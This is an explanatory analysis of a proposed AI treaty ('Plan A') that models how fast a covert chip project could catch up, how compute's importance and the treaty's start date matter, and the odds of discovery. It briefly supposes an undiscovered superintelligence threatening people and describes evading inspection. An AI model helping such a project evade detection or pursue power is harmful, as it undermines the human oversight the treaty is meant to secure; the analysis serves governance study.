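In Plan A, the deal begins about a year before AI systems can take over programming from people. One of the planners has written that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point, and less worrying if it began well before. This seems right, because a late deal might leave a hidden project with only the last stage to complete and with AI researchers ready to help.

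*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if compute keeps growing after the treaty starts, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though it starts just as far behind.

### If everyone else stops

The effect of a slow hidden project also depends on what the rest of the world is doing. In Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little, because the declared AI systems would keep improving and stay ahead of it for years. The long pause from the mid-2030s would give it a chance to catch up, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish the necessary safety research within about a decade of signing the deal.

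One critic proposed destroying many of the chips, the factories and the machines that supply them, so that nobody could restart quickly if the treaty failed. AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips could matter once the others were destroyed. By 2040 a covert project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research, while everybody else had made no progress.

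The critic was less worried, putting the chance that spies would find the project at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it once it was found. Even an undiscovered superintelligence would need factories, robots and more chips before it could threaten anyone, and building these would attract attention. The critic also thought that governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would be too frightened of AI to cheat. Another reader disagreed with this last point because each country could still gain power by building a slightly better AI than the treaty allowed.

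### Which assumptions matter most

The pace depends less on the number of hidden chips than on *a*, the importance of compute to research. The planners' 80% interval for the number of chips spans a factor of 14, but if *a* is ½, this changes the pace by less than a factor of four. A project with 500,000 chips takes about 6 years to match one year of racing if *a* is ⅓, 14 years if it is ½, and 200 years if it is 1.

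The starting date could matter more than either, because a project that begins with AI systems already able to do research may have little work left. The effect is hard to quantify because nobody knows how much compute the last stage would take.

Once signed, a treaty could influence algorithmic progress more than any of the other assumptions, and that progress affects both the project's speed and its chance of discovery. If other governments have a 10% chance of finding the project each year, a project that needs 14 years has a 23% chance of finishing unnoticed. If leaked algorithms cut the time to five years, the chance rises to 59%.
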